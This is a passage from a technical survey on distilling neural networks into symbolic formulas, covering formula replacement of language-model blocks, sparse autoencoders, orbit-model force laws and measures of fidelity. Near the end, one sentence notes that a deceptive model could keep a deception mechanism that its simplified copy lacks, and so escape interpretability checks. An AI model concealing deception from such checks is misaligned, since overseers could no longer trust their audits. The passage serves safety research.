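The networks in the earlier tests were small, and several had a part designed to compute a single function, such as the force between two particles. Large language models have no such part. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which is small by current standards, represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of 1,536 numbers, called activations, and passes the list through 28 layers. In each layer, a feed-forward block computes an update to the list using 8,960 intermediate numbers.

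Formula search is impractical with 1,536 variables, because a single 15-node tree shape with three operators and one constant allows about $7 \times 10^{28}$ expressions. The model's functions are also hard to locate. One task can involve many layers, and one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so even a perfect formula for a neuron might explain little. Some researchers therefore compress the activations into fewer variables, while others expand them into many more, with only a few active at a time.

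### Formulas in place of feed-forward blocks

Tan and colleagues took the first route with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They compressed the activations with principal component analysis (PCA), the linear counterpart of an autoencoder. For each feed-forward block, they kept the 32 directions in which the inputs vary most and the 8 directions in which the outputs vary most. They then used PySR on 6,000 samples from Wikipedia text to search for eight formulas, each computing one output component from the 32 input components. The replacement block compresses the input, evaluates the eight formulas and expands the results back to 1,536 numbers.

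They measured the damage by perplexity. If $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_N$ are the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next in a text, its perplexity on that text is

$$(p_1\,p_2 \cdots p_N)^{-1/N}.$$

A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The unmodified model had a perplexity of 10.79.

One control removes the block, and the other keeps the original block but compresses its inputs and outputs in the same way, which isolates the effect of compression. Tan and colleagues ranked the blocks by how much harm each replacement did on its own, then replaced them one after another, starting with the least harmful.

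| Blocks replaced | Added perplexity: formulas | Compression only | Block removed | Speed gain with formulas | Memory saved with formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.451 | 0.565 | 2.4% | 158 MB (2.7%) |
| 3 | 1.651 | 1.653 | 2.249 | 7.4% | 473 MB (8.0%) |
| 4 | 2.547 | 2.955 | 3.815 | 9.8% | 630 MB (10.7%) |
| 7 | 6.375 | 10.059 | 9.262 | 18.7% | 1,103 MB (18.7%) |
| 10 | 19.723 | 58.727 | 40.816 | 28.8% | 1,575 MB (26.8%) |

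Tan and colleagues write that the formulas beat the compression-only control, but also that the two reduce performance by nearly the same amount in most cases. Their figures support the second statement for one to three blocks. From four blocks on, the formulas do better, and at ten blocks they reduce performance by about a third as much as the control. This may be because the original blocks were not trained on such reduced inputs, whereas the search fitted the formulas to them.

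Not every block tolerates this treatment. In the second layer, compression alone added 4.8 to the perplexity, and the formulas added 1,982.

Removing the least important block worsens performance by 0.565, and replacing it with formulas instead recovers only about a fifth of that. With four blocks, the formulas recover a third. Even these figures may overstate what the formulas contribute. PCA subtracts the average before compressing and adds it back when expanding, so part of the recovery may come from restoring the block's average output. A control that always outputs this average would show how much the formulas themselves add.

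Only the versions with up to four replaced blocks lie on the Pareto front of speed and perplexity among similar open models, although Tan and colleagues state that all the versions with one to seven do. The version with five has the same perplexity as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (14.21) but is slower, at 5,302 tokens per second compared with 6,048. The versions with six and seven are worse than Llama on both measures. Perplexity per token is also an imperfect way to compare models that split text into tokens differently.

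These formulas explain very little. A principal component is a direction in which the activations vary a lot, and it may not mean anything. To understand a formula, a reader would first have to interpret its 32 variables, and the compression and expansion steps take 61,440 numbers to define. Tan and colleagues judge the formulas by perplexity, speed and memory, and don't print any of the formulas. The experiment does show that, on Wikipedia text, the model can lose most of what some of its blocks compute and still predict fairly well.

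### Formulas for a language model's arithmetic

For arithmetic tasks, one can treat the whole language model as a function from a few numbers to one number, so no compression is needed. Tan and colleagues asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to add, multiply, convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, and count the 1s in a string of six binary digits. A script extracted the number from each reply, and PySR searched for a formula that gave the same numbers.

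As with multiplication, the correct formulas for addition and temperature were on the Pareto front, but the scoring rule selected longer ones. For counting, the correct formula was not on the front, and the selected one uses only the first four of the six digits. Either the model's answers hardly depend on the last two digits, or the search failed to find how they do. There are only 64 possible strings, so a table of the model's answers would show which is true and be easier to read than the formula.

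Tan and colleagues suggest that the trouble with counting may be related to a proven limit: transformers of limited precision cannot count exactly. The proofs concern inputs of any length, so they don't explain errors on six digits.

Tan and colleagues also don't report how closely the selected formulas match the model's answers, and at least one formula looks wrong. As printed, the temperature formula converts 30 °C to about 32 °F, when the right answer is 86 °F. They describe the model as mostly correct on this task, so the printed formula is probably missing a term. Even a formula that closely matched the model's answers would not show how the model computes them.

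### Sparse autoencoders

The second route starts from the superposition hypothesis, which says that a language model represents more features than its activation space has dimensions. Under this hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in that space, and the directions overlap. Only a few features are active on any one token, so the activations are a sum of a few of these directions.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the features. It turns the activations $x$ into a much longer list $z$ and then rebuilds them:

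$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero. The basic loss is

$$\lVert x - \hat x \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second, as in a SINDy autoencoder, penalises size, here the size of the latent variables themselves. It pushes most of them to zero. Some newer designs drop the penalty and simply keep the $k$ largest values. Researchers call the latent variables features, and they usually name one by looking at the texts that activate it most.

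These features could serve as the variables of a formula. The decoder already is one, since it writes the activations as a sum in which each active feature $z_j$ multiplies a fixed direction $d_j$. Suppose the SAE reads the activations just before the model's output. Each possible next token $t$ has its own list of weights $u_t$, and the model's score for that token is roughly $u_t \cdot x$. Substituting the rebuilt activations gives

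$$\text{score}_t \approx \sum_j (d_j \cdot u_t)\, z_j + \text{constant}.$$

This is a linear formula with readable variables, if the features are labeled accurately. Its coefficients come directly from the weights, without any search, and only a few dozen terms are nonzero on a typical token. For an SAE in an earlier layer, the formula gives only a feature's direct effect on the output and omits its effects through later layers.

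### What a feature does to the output

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, use coefficients of this kind to describe features without example texts. For each feature, they compute which output tokens its decoder direction promotes, which input tokens its encoder responds to, and how the feature changes what the next layer attends to. They count a feature as "semantic" if its ten highest-scoring tokens look alike and have similar internal representations, and its effect is concentrated on a few tokens. One such feature promotes "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen".

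About a quarter of the features in two Gemma-2 models passed this test on the output side. That share depends on cutoffs that Liu and Deng set by inspection, so the pattern across layers is more informative. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no features in the first layers promote a coherent group of output tokens, but more than half do in the last layer. On the input side, the share of coherent features falls in later layers.

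They then checked the predictions by setting single features to zero. For each of 100 semantic features per layer, they took the text that activates the feature most and measured the change in the score of its top token. For comparison, they removed a non-semantic feature of similar strength at the same position. Removing the semantic feature had the larger effect in 88–100% of the pairs. Its median effect was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer and model, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the non-semantic feature.

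This is good evidence that the coefficients predict something real. But each test used only the text that suits the feature best, and the coefficients in a formula must hold across texts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested this in Gemma-2-2B by removing the same feature in many contexts and comparing the resulting changes in the scores of all tokens. If a feature had a fixed set of coefficients, the changes would all point in one direction and differ only in size.

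That was rare. Features tied to stored facts, such as which country a city belongs to, more often had effects with some structure, though these usually varied along several directions. Features that support an operation on the text, such as copying the word that followed an earlier phrase, mostly had effects with no simple pattern. A copying feature should raise the score of whichever word the model is copying, so its effect depends on that word. A formula would need a second variable for the word and a term that combines the two variables. Hoang and colleagues conclude that a feature can be interpretable and causally important without having a stable effect of its own.

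### Larger dictionaries give different features

A formula's variables also should not depend on a researcher's arbitrary choice. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAE features are "canonical", meaning unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They compared SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small.

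One experiment tested completeness by adding features from a larger sparse autoencoder (SAE) to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. In a comparison of the two smallest SAEs, 657 of the larger one's 1,536 features had no close counterpart in the smaller one, including a feature that responds to the phrase "make sure".

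Bigger SAEs also merge features, so increasing an SAE's size is not a complete remedy. Leask and colleagues illustrate why with coloured shapes. An SAE can represent three colours and three shapes with six features, two of which are active for a blue square. An SAE with nine features can use one for each combination, so only one is active for a blue square, which lowers the sparsity penalty.

To look for such combinations, they trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 features. The second SAE split the feature for Albert Einstein into parts that include scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words that begin with a capital E. Given the descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions,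 so the parts don't fully account for the features.

The size of the SAE therefore changes the rule. With six features, a rule about blue squares needs the product $z_{\text{blue}} \cdot z_{\text{square}}$, but with nine it needs only one variable, because the encoder has already combined color and shape. Leask and colleagues sensibly recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Because the complexity of a formula over features depends on this choice, it is by itself little evidence of the model's complexity.

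### Random baselines

A more basic objection is that the usual tests of SAEs may not measure whether the features are real. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four kinds of SAE the correct numbers of total and active features.

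When all the directions were equally common, three of the four SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the 3,200 directions, and one of them found only three. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features for every input, found 99.9%. When some directions were much more common than others, as is likely in real text, TopK found 43% and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them the most common ones. Like ordinary autoencoders, SAEs can reconstruct their input well without identifying the latent variables. TopK's success with equally common directions shows that the data contained enough information to identify them.

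Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with SAEs whose training was restricted. One baseline freezes the decoder's directions at random values, and another freezes the encoder's. A third, the "soft-frozen" baseline, starts the decoder's directions at random and lets training move each one only as far as a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction.

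On Gemma-2-2B, the soft-frozen version came close to full training. It explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85%, and its features were almost as easy for a language model to describe (0.88 against 0.90). It did as well or better at editing single facts. Even a fully frozen decoder matched a trained SAE at detecting a given topic with a single feature (both had an accuracy of 0.70), though with tens of thousands of features, some will match a topic by chance.

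These results undermine the tests, but the soft-frozen baseline is less random than it sounds. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a decoder direction to turn 37 degrees from its random starting point. A direction that started at right angles to a target can then reach a similarity of 0.6 with it, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The decoder can therefore still learn a lot during training. The fully frozen versions, in which the encoder or the decoder stays random, explained only 58–60% of the variance and did clearly worse at editing facts. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs.

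Liu and Deng's weight-based test should be harder to pass by chance, because a random decoder direction is unlikely to promote ten variants of the same word. Running it on the frozen baselines would be a useful check.

### Wrong force laws from an accurate orbit model

The doubts so far concern the variables, but distillation can also fail when the variables are well understood. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used two masses and a distance and still got formulas that make no physical sense.

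They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance in new systems. To see whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation, they trained it further on examples of the force between a planet and its star, and then had it predict the force in other systems. PySR searched for a formula that gave the predicted forces from the true masses and the true distance. Five samples of predictions gave five formulas:

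| Sample | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | $m_1m_2/r^2$ |
| 1 | $\left(\sin\left(\dfrac{1}{\sin(r - 0.24)}\right) + 1.45\right) \cdot \dfrac{1}{1/r + m_2}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Such a formula can closely match the forces the model predicts and still be wrong about the planets. It is then a true finding about the model, and it is useful to users because a model with the wrong force law may fail on any task that depends on forces.

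As a control, Vafa and colleagues replaced the transformer with a method that looks up the two most similar cases by their true masses, positions and speeds. PySR then recovered Newton's law from all five samples. This rules out a simple failure of the search, so the transformer's force predictions do not follow Newton's law closely.

It is unclear whether they follow the five printed formulas. Vafa and colleagues report no fitting errors for the formulas, and the second and fifth suggest that the fits are poor. A planet in the simulation has at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so one of these two formulas is practically constant. If $m_1$ is the planet's mass in solar masses, the second equals 0.540 for every planet, and if $m_2$ is, the fifth equals 0.858.

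Vafa and colleagues drew each sample of 1,000 points at random from the same test set. They conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but random samples from one set have no systematic differences for the model to respond to. It seems more likely that no short formula fits the predictions and that the search returned a different bad fit each time. The lack of a short formula would still be a finding about the model, but the particular sines and cosines would mean nothing.

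Evidence that doesn't depend on formulas supports their broader conclusion. They trained the transformer further on 100 small data sets, each with a correct output that was a simple function of the masses, positions and speeds. On new orbits, it often gave similar answers for very different physical states and different answers for similar ones.

### Kepler instead of Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the failure comes from how Vafa and colleagues set up the transformer. Vafa's group divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token, so the representations of neighbouring positions were unrelated at the start of training. Even after training, the best linear prediction of a coordinate from its token's internal representation explained only 86% of the variance. Such imprecise representations would make it hard for the model to compute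 distances, and harder still to compute forces.

Liu and colleagues instead gave a transformer continuous coordinates, and added noise to the past positions during training so that the model learned to tolerate its own errors. They also varied how many past positions it could see. Two are enough in Newton's mechanics, because for a short time step $\Delta t$

$$r_{i+1} \approx 2r_i - r_{i-1} + a_i\,\Delta t^2,$$

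where $r_i$ is the position at step $i$ and $a_i$ is the acceleration that gravity causes. A model that sees only two positions has to work out $a_i$. One that sees a hundred can instead do what Johannes Kepler did, fitting an ellipse to the past orbit and continuing along it.

The models' internal activations matched this account. Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for known quantities, testing whether a weighted sum of the activations gives each quantity.

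| Past positions visible | Variance explained: force | Variance explained: shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

The models given more of the past also predicted better over long stretches, since an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training a transformer to predict well therefore does not favor Newton's description. A formula search that assumes forces could return a meaningless formula for a model that uses ellipses, even if a short and correct formula for the ellipse exists.

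The reply by Liu and colleagues explains a good deal, but its test was easier than that of Vafa and colleagues. Every orbit has the same central mass, so the force depends only on the distance, while Vafa and colleagues varied the masses as well. Liu and colleagues also did not distill a formula. Their probes can find only quantities that someone has thought to look for, and Liu and colleagues suggest using symbolic regression on the internal activations to remove that limit.

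## Measuring how closely a formula matches its network

Vafa and colleagues did not report fitting errors for their force laws, and neither did Tan and colleagues for their formulas for a language model's arithmetic, so it is unclear how well those formulas describe the models. Fidelity can be measured in several ways, and a formula can do well on one measure and badly on another. Here, $f$ is a block of the network, $s$ is the formula meant to describe it, and $z$ is the block's input, such as a list of latent variables.

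### Error on the block's own outputs

The simplest measure compares the formula with the block on recorded inputs $z_1, \dots, z_n$:

$$\frac{\sum_i \lVert f(z_i) - s(z_i) \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert f(z_i) - \bar f \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar f$ is the block's average output. This is the unexplained share of the variance, or $1 - R^2$. It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for a formula that does no better than a constant.

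This measure doesn't account for how the error affects the rest of the network, and it gives rare inputs little weight even when they greatly affect performance. Koul and colleagues' Breakout network, for example, lost almost half its score because of one rare situation.

### Performance after replacement

Putting the formula in the block's place takes the rest of the network into account. If $N_f$ is the original network, $N_s$ is the same network with the formula inside, and $\ell$ is the loss on some data, the measure is

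$$\ell(N_s) - \ell(N_f).$$

Tan and colleagues, for example, measured how much perplexity their formulas added to a language model. A difference near zero shows that the formula is good enough for the task, but the two networks may still give different outputs. Two classifiers that are each right on 90% of inputs can differ on up to 20% of them. A stricter measure is how often $N_s$ and $N_f$ give the same output.

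Research on networks trained to imitate other networks suggests that the distinction between fidelity (matching the original network's predictions) and accuracy matters in practice. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) reports that the imitators often make very different predictions from the originals, even when the imitators are large enough to match them perfectly. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) finds only a weak correlation between fidelity and performance in language models. In *Physics-Aware Distillation of a Grid Foundation Model for Real-Time Edge Inference* (2026), the training method that best reproduced the original's predictions of power generators' output was not the one that best predicted the correct output.

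### How errors grow over a roll-out

A formula for latent dynamics has to run on its own output, so a good match on single steps is not enough. To measure the roll-out error, one starts the network and the formula from the same state, applies each of them $h$ times, and takes the distance between the results:

$$e_h = \lVert z_h - \hat z_h \rVert, \qquad z_{t+1} = f(z_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = s(\hat z_t).$$

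Suppose that one step of the formula is never off by more than $\delta$, and that it never multiplies the distance between two states by more than $L$. Each step then multiplies the existing error by at most $L$ and adds at most $\delta$, so

$$e_h \le \delta\,\frac{L^h - 1}{L - 1} \quad (L \neq 1), \qquad e_h \le h\delta \quad (L = 1).$$

In *SJEPA*, Huang (2026) proves this bound for learned latent dynamics. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) contains an earlier version for programs that plan with a learned model.

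For a small example, let the network compute $1.1z$ and the formula $1.1z + 0.01$, and start both at zero. The network stays at zero. The formula gives 0.01, then $1.1 \times 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.021$, then 0.0331. After 50 steps it has reached 11.6, more than a thousand times the one-step error. The same one-step error is harmless if the factor is below 1:

| Factor $L$ | Error after 1 step | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
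|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 11.64 |

The bound requires $\delta$ to be the largest one-step error anywhere, while a formula search usually minimises the average error. A formula with a tiny average error can therefore still become inaccurate if its path passes through a region where it fits badly.

In *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026) trained a small network to give the rates of change of a simulated magnet that floats above a coil, then distilled it with the search engine behind PySR. The formula that best fit the rates had a complexity of 30, but a formula of complexity 23 did better on whole trajectories.

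Kötz and colleagues simulate every candidate and keep the one with the lowest trajectory error, discarding any that become unstable or ignore the control input. This is a sensible rule for any equation that has to run forward in time, and PySR's usual score does not include it. But they compared the trajectories with recordings of the magnet, not with the network's trajectories. The simpler formula was more accurate on those recordings, but the comparison doesn't show whether it also matched the network more closely.

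For chaotic systems, even an excellent formula's predictions soon diverge from the network's, so researchers often compare the overall shape of the paths instead. Tan and colleagues' Lorenz formulas pass this test, although their predictions must have differed from the network's on the new runs, because they were more accurate.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Agreement on unfamiliar inputs needs no new formula. One computes the same measures on inputs from a different source. For outputs that are probabilities, a common choice is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with their average $M$:

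$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac12\,\text{KL}(P \,\Vert\, M) + \tfrac12\,\text{KL}(Q \,\Vert\, M).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the result is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, used this divergence and the share of identical predictions to test simplified transformers. They trained small two-layer transformers to predict the right closing bracket, using 200,000 strings of nested brackets with 20 kinds of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. They simplified the second layer's attention by keeping only the few directions in which its internal vectors vary most, much as PCA does.

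With four directions, the simplified transformer matched almost 100% of the original's predictions on strings whose bracket patterns had occurred in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect but the simplified version often gave different answers, so someone who studied only the simplified version would have underestimated the original.

A simplified model can also differ from its network by being more accurate. When Friedman and colleagues made each position in a transformer attend to a single earlier position, the simplified version matched the original everywhere except on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate than the original, which got about 75% right.

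They found similar gaps in larger code-completion models trained on Java. The simplified versions matched these models less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gaps seemed larger for predictions that depend on one precise detail, such as which bracket is open. Tan and colleagues fitted and tested the formulas they put into a language model only on Wikipedia text, so those formulas may also match less well on other kinds of text.

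Kötz and colleagues also use the formula to search for control signals that should make the magnet break a safety requirement, then try these signals on the simulated magnet. In one example, the formula predicted a violation of 2.13 on the requirement's own scale, and the actual violation was 2.01. If the magnet does not break the requirement, they add the run to the training data and distil again. For two of three requirements, they always found a real violation within four rounds, and for the third, they found one in six of ten attempts.

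### Deliberate changes to a variable

A formula can agree with a network on new data and still use the wrong variables, as long as the right and wrong variables stay correlated. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example from criminal justice. Suppose a model predicts whether someone will be arrested again from age and criminal history, but not from race. Because age and criminal history are both correlated with race in the data, an imitation that uses race could make nearly the same predictions. Rudin thinks this may have happened when the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a proprietary risk score, and concluded that the score depended on race.

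Changing one variable and leaving the others alone would expose the imitation. For a latent variable $z_j$, one adds an amount $a$ and compares the effects on the network and on the formula:

$$\Delta_j f = f(z + a\,e_j) - f(z), \qquad \Delta_j s = s(z + a\,e_j) - s(z),$$

where $e_j$ is a list with a 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. The two effects should match for every variable, over many starting points and several values of $a$.

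The change has to be made in the original network. *DifFRACT* (2026), which diagrams causes and effects inside an image generator, explains why. The diagram comes from a simplified replacement of the generator, so an experiment on the replacement would agree with the diagram by construction, and only an experiment on the original generator can show that the diagram is wrong.

If the network's internals are not available, one can still remove parts of the input one at a time and compare how the formula's output and the network's output change. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) uses this method to test whether an open language model can explain a closed one. This test is stricter than comparing outputs and less strict than comparing internals.

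Even when a test changes values deliberately, its result depends on which new values are used. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) examines scores for "circuits", small sets of network parts that supposedly carry out a task. To score a circuit, researchers overwrite everything outside it and check whether the network still behaves the same way. On a task that involves comparing numbers, the score ranked the worse of two candidate circuits higher in 4.4% of cases when the overwritten parts received values sampled from other inputs, and in 53.4% when they received zeros. Zeros did better on another task, where the score ranked a candidate above the known correct circuit 3.9% of the time with zeros and 33.9% with average values. For a latent variable, it therefore seems wise to try several changes and to stay within the range that occurs in the data.

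### Smoothing the network before distilling it

Dhar, Fong and Motani (2026), in *Teaching the Teacher*, argue that formulas often fit badly because ordinary networks learn "spiky" functions, which change sharply between nearby inputs. Short formulas are usually much smoother. Their remedy is to smooth the network during training by adding one of two penalties to its loss:

$$\text{Jacobian: } \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert J_x f(x) \rVert_F^2, \qquad \text{Lipschitz: } \lambda \sum_l \lVert W_l \rVert_2.$$

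The Jacobian $J_x f$ contains the output's derivative with respect to each input, so penalizing it flattens the function near the training data. The Lipschitz penalty limits how much each layer's weights $W_l$ can stretch any input, which flattens the function everywhere.

Dhar and colleagues tested both penalties on 20 public data sets, including house prices, fuel consumption and the stability of electricity grids, with 50 trials for each. The formulas' average $R^2$ was 0.053 higher with the Jacobian penalty and 0.036 higher with the Lipschitz penalty than for formulas from ordinary networks. The formulas improved on every data set, but three data sets account for more than half of the total Jacobian gain, and the median gain was only 0.028. The comparison also favored the smoothed networks, because Dhar and colleagues tried eight penalty strengths and kept the one that did best on the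 training data, but made only one attempt with the ordinary network.

Smoothing also changes the network considerably:

| Model | California Housing: $R^2$ | Sensitivity | Concrete Strength: $R^2$ | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.771 | 34.94 | 0.843 | 4.17 |
| Jacobian penalty, $\lambda = 0.3$ | 0.559 | 0.39 | 0.621 | 0.43 |
| Formula fitted directly to the data | 0.427 | 0.63 | 0.097 | 1.86 |

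Sensitivity is the average size of the derivatives. At this setting, both networks lose more than a quarter of their $R^2$, though Dhar and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small.

This method does little to help explain a network that is already in use, because the formula describes a different, less accurate network. Smoothing can also make high fidelity trivial, since a strong enough penalty makes the network's output constant and a single number then describes it perfectly. The $R^2$ scores also appear to measure how well the formulas predict the data, not how closely they match either network.

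The change to the network does not matter to someone who only wants a good formula for the data. The obvious alternative for that person is to search for a formula in the data directly, but the results for the 20 data sets do not compare the two approaches.

### Formulas for one neighbourhood

When no short formula fits a whole network, one can still describe it near a single input. LIME, a widely used method, samples points around the input and fits a weighted sum of the variables to the network's outputs. SLIME, which Fong and Motani introduced in 2025, fits a formula instead. In Tan and colleagues' version, PySR minimises

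$$\sum_{z \,\in\, \text{random points}} \pi(z)\,[f(z) - s(z)]^2 \;+\; M \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{real neighbours}} [f(z) - s(z)]^2.$$

The weight $\pi(z)$ is larger for random points closer to the chosen input, and $M$ sets the importance of the nearest real examples.

Tan and colleagues compared the two methods on six classification data sets (Iris, Wine, Breast Cancer, Pima Diabetes, German Credit and Adult) and two regression data sets (Concrete and California Housing). For each data set, they trained a small network, picked five inputs at random, and tested the local explanations against the network on 500 new points around each input.

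SLIME was usually more faithful to the network than LIME. At the chosen input, SLIME's probabilities were closer to the network's in 27 of 30 classification cases, and LIME's were closer in one. Across the surrounding points, LIME had the lower error in four of the 30. In one case from Adult, a set of census records, SLIME matched the network better at the input (a divergence of 0.04 against LIME's 0.38) but was far worse around it (an error of 15.94 against LIME's 1.17).

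On the regression data, SLIME had a higher $R^2$ than LIME in all ten cases. SLIME's $R^2$ was negative in four cases, so a constant would have fitted better there. LIME's $R^2$ was negative in nine and fell as low as −74. A straight-line fit to the same neighbourhood should do at least about as well as a constant, so LIME, which ran on its default settings, probably fitted a wider area. This comparison therefore can't be used to determine how much of SLIME's advantage comes from using formulas instead of straight lines.

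A local formula also gives up any claim about the network as a whole. For one district in the California data, SLIME found $-0.36x_2 + 1.43x_0/x_5$. For another it found

$$\frac{16.22x_6}{x_7 + 79.84} + \frac{x_0}{x_5} + 13.07.$$

Neither formula indicates where it stops being valid, and neither can replace the network, since every new input would need its own search.

### Errors from the encoder, the formula and the decoder

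When an autoencoder surrounds the formula, a prediction can go wrong in three places. The encoder may discard information, the formula may compute the wrong latent variables, and the decoder may turn correct latent variables into the wrong measurements. Let $x$ be the true measurements at some moment, $z = \varphi(x)$ their encoded form, and $\hat z$ the formula's prediction of $z$. The total error splits into two parts:

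$$x - \psi(\hat z) = \underbrace{x - \psi(z)}_{\text{encoder and decoder}} + \underbrace{\psi(z) - \psi(\hat z)}_{\text{formula}}.$$

*mLaSDI* (2025) derives an error bound with the same two parts. To separate the encoder's error from the decoder's, one can freeze the encoder and train a stronger decoder. Any error this removes came from the old decoder, and some of the remaining error may come from information the encoder discarded.

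Splitting the error into reconstruction and latent-dynamics parts shows where improvement would help. *Learning Aerosol Coagulation Dynamics in Latent Space with a Scale-Covariant Neural ODE* (2026) reports a reconstruction error 4.9 times as large as the latent-dynamics error in a model of how airborne particles merge. The two errors can reinforce or partly cancel each other, so with sizes of 4.9 and 1, the total lies between 3.9 and 5.9. If they partly cancel, removing the latent-dynamics error with a perfect equation could make the final prediction worse.

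A decoder can also magnify the formula's error. In a representative run of Ding's noisy Lorenz test, the autoencoder rebuilt the measurements with an error of 1.6%. The formula's error in the latent rates of change was 6.2%, and it grew to 10.1% after the decoder translated those rates back into measurements.

Tan and colleagues similarly separated the effects of compression and formulas in a language model by running a control with compression alone. In the model's first feed-forward block, compression alone added 89.6 to the perplexity, and compression with formulas added 106.7, so compression caused most of the increase. In the second block, the formulas caused nearly all of it.

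An encoder trained together with the equation, as in the SINDy autoencoder, can also lower the latent error just by shrinking the latent variables. In the extreme case that Huang describes, the encoder maps every input to the same point, and an equation that predicts no change has zero latent error.

Retraining after replacement makes the errors harder to separate. Suppose a block computes $2z$, the formula computes $1.8z$, and the decoder passes the result on unchanged. If the decoder learns to multiply by $10/9$ during retraining, the final output is correct, but the formula still differs from the block by 10%. Tan and colleagues retrained the encoder in their Lorenz test, and Schönfeld and colleagues retrained the network that used their rainfall equation, so the final scores in both studies measure how well the formula and the retrained network work together. Measuring how well a formula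 matches the original block requires testing it before retraining, with the rest of the network frozen.

### Rudin's objection and the reply

Rudin objects to explaining black boxes when the decisions are important, as in medicine or parole, and advises building a readable model from the start instead. An explanation that matched the black box completely could replace it. Any other explanation is wrong in some cases; if it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong about one case in ten, and a judge who can't tell which cases those are has little reason to trust it in any of them.

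Unlike many other kinds of explanation, a formula produced by symbolic distillation can replace the block it explains. The explanation then matches the model exactly, because the formula is what the model now computes. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) makes the same point about a readable model with 50,000 parameters that imitates a network with six million. Someone who agrees with Rudin could discard the network and predict with the readable model, whose explanations would then be "faithful by design".

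The reply is correct, and it is largely in line with Rudin's advice, since the result is a readable model, though one derived from a black box. But it applies only to the part that the formula replaces, and an encoder and decoder on either side remain as opaque as before. The new model's accuracy also has to be tested from scratch. When Tan and colleagues replaced ten blocks of their language model, the formulas were perfectly faithful to the new model, but its perplexity was almost three times the original's.

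Replacing the network with a formula also can't explain decisions the network has already made, or a network that stays in use. In those cases the gap between the two matters as much as Rudin says, particularly when the explanation serves as a safety check. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) considers researchers who find no signs of deception in a simplified copy of a model. The original could still contain a mechanism for deception that the copy lacks.

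## Whether people can understand the resulting formulas

Rudin's advice to build readable models assumes that someone can read them. A short formula can closely match the network it approximates and still be of little use to a reader, especially if its variables come from an encoder.

### Three meanings of "interpretable"

Researchers may call a formula interpretable because it is short, because its variables have known meanings, or because it lets a person predict what the model will do and correct its mistakes. A formula in latent variables can easily be short without meeting either of the other two criteria.

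Suppose that 100 sensors in an unheated two-storey building measure how much warmer the air is than outdoors, and that an autoencoder compresses the readings into two latent variables. With time in days, these obey

$$\dot z_1 = -3z_1 + z_2, \qquad \dot z_2 = z_1 - 3z_2.$$

The equations are short, and a reader can work out from them that both variables, $z_1$ and $z_2$, shrink to zero. But someone measuring temperatures in the building can't use them, because the encoder that turns 100 readings into $z_1$ and $z_2$ is still a neural network.

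Now suppose someone discovers that $z_1$ is the average reading upstairs and $z_2$ the average downstairs. Rewriting the first equation as

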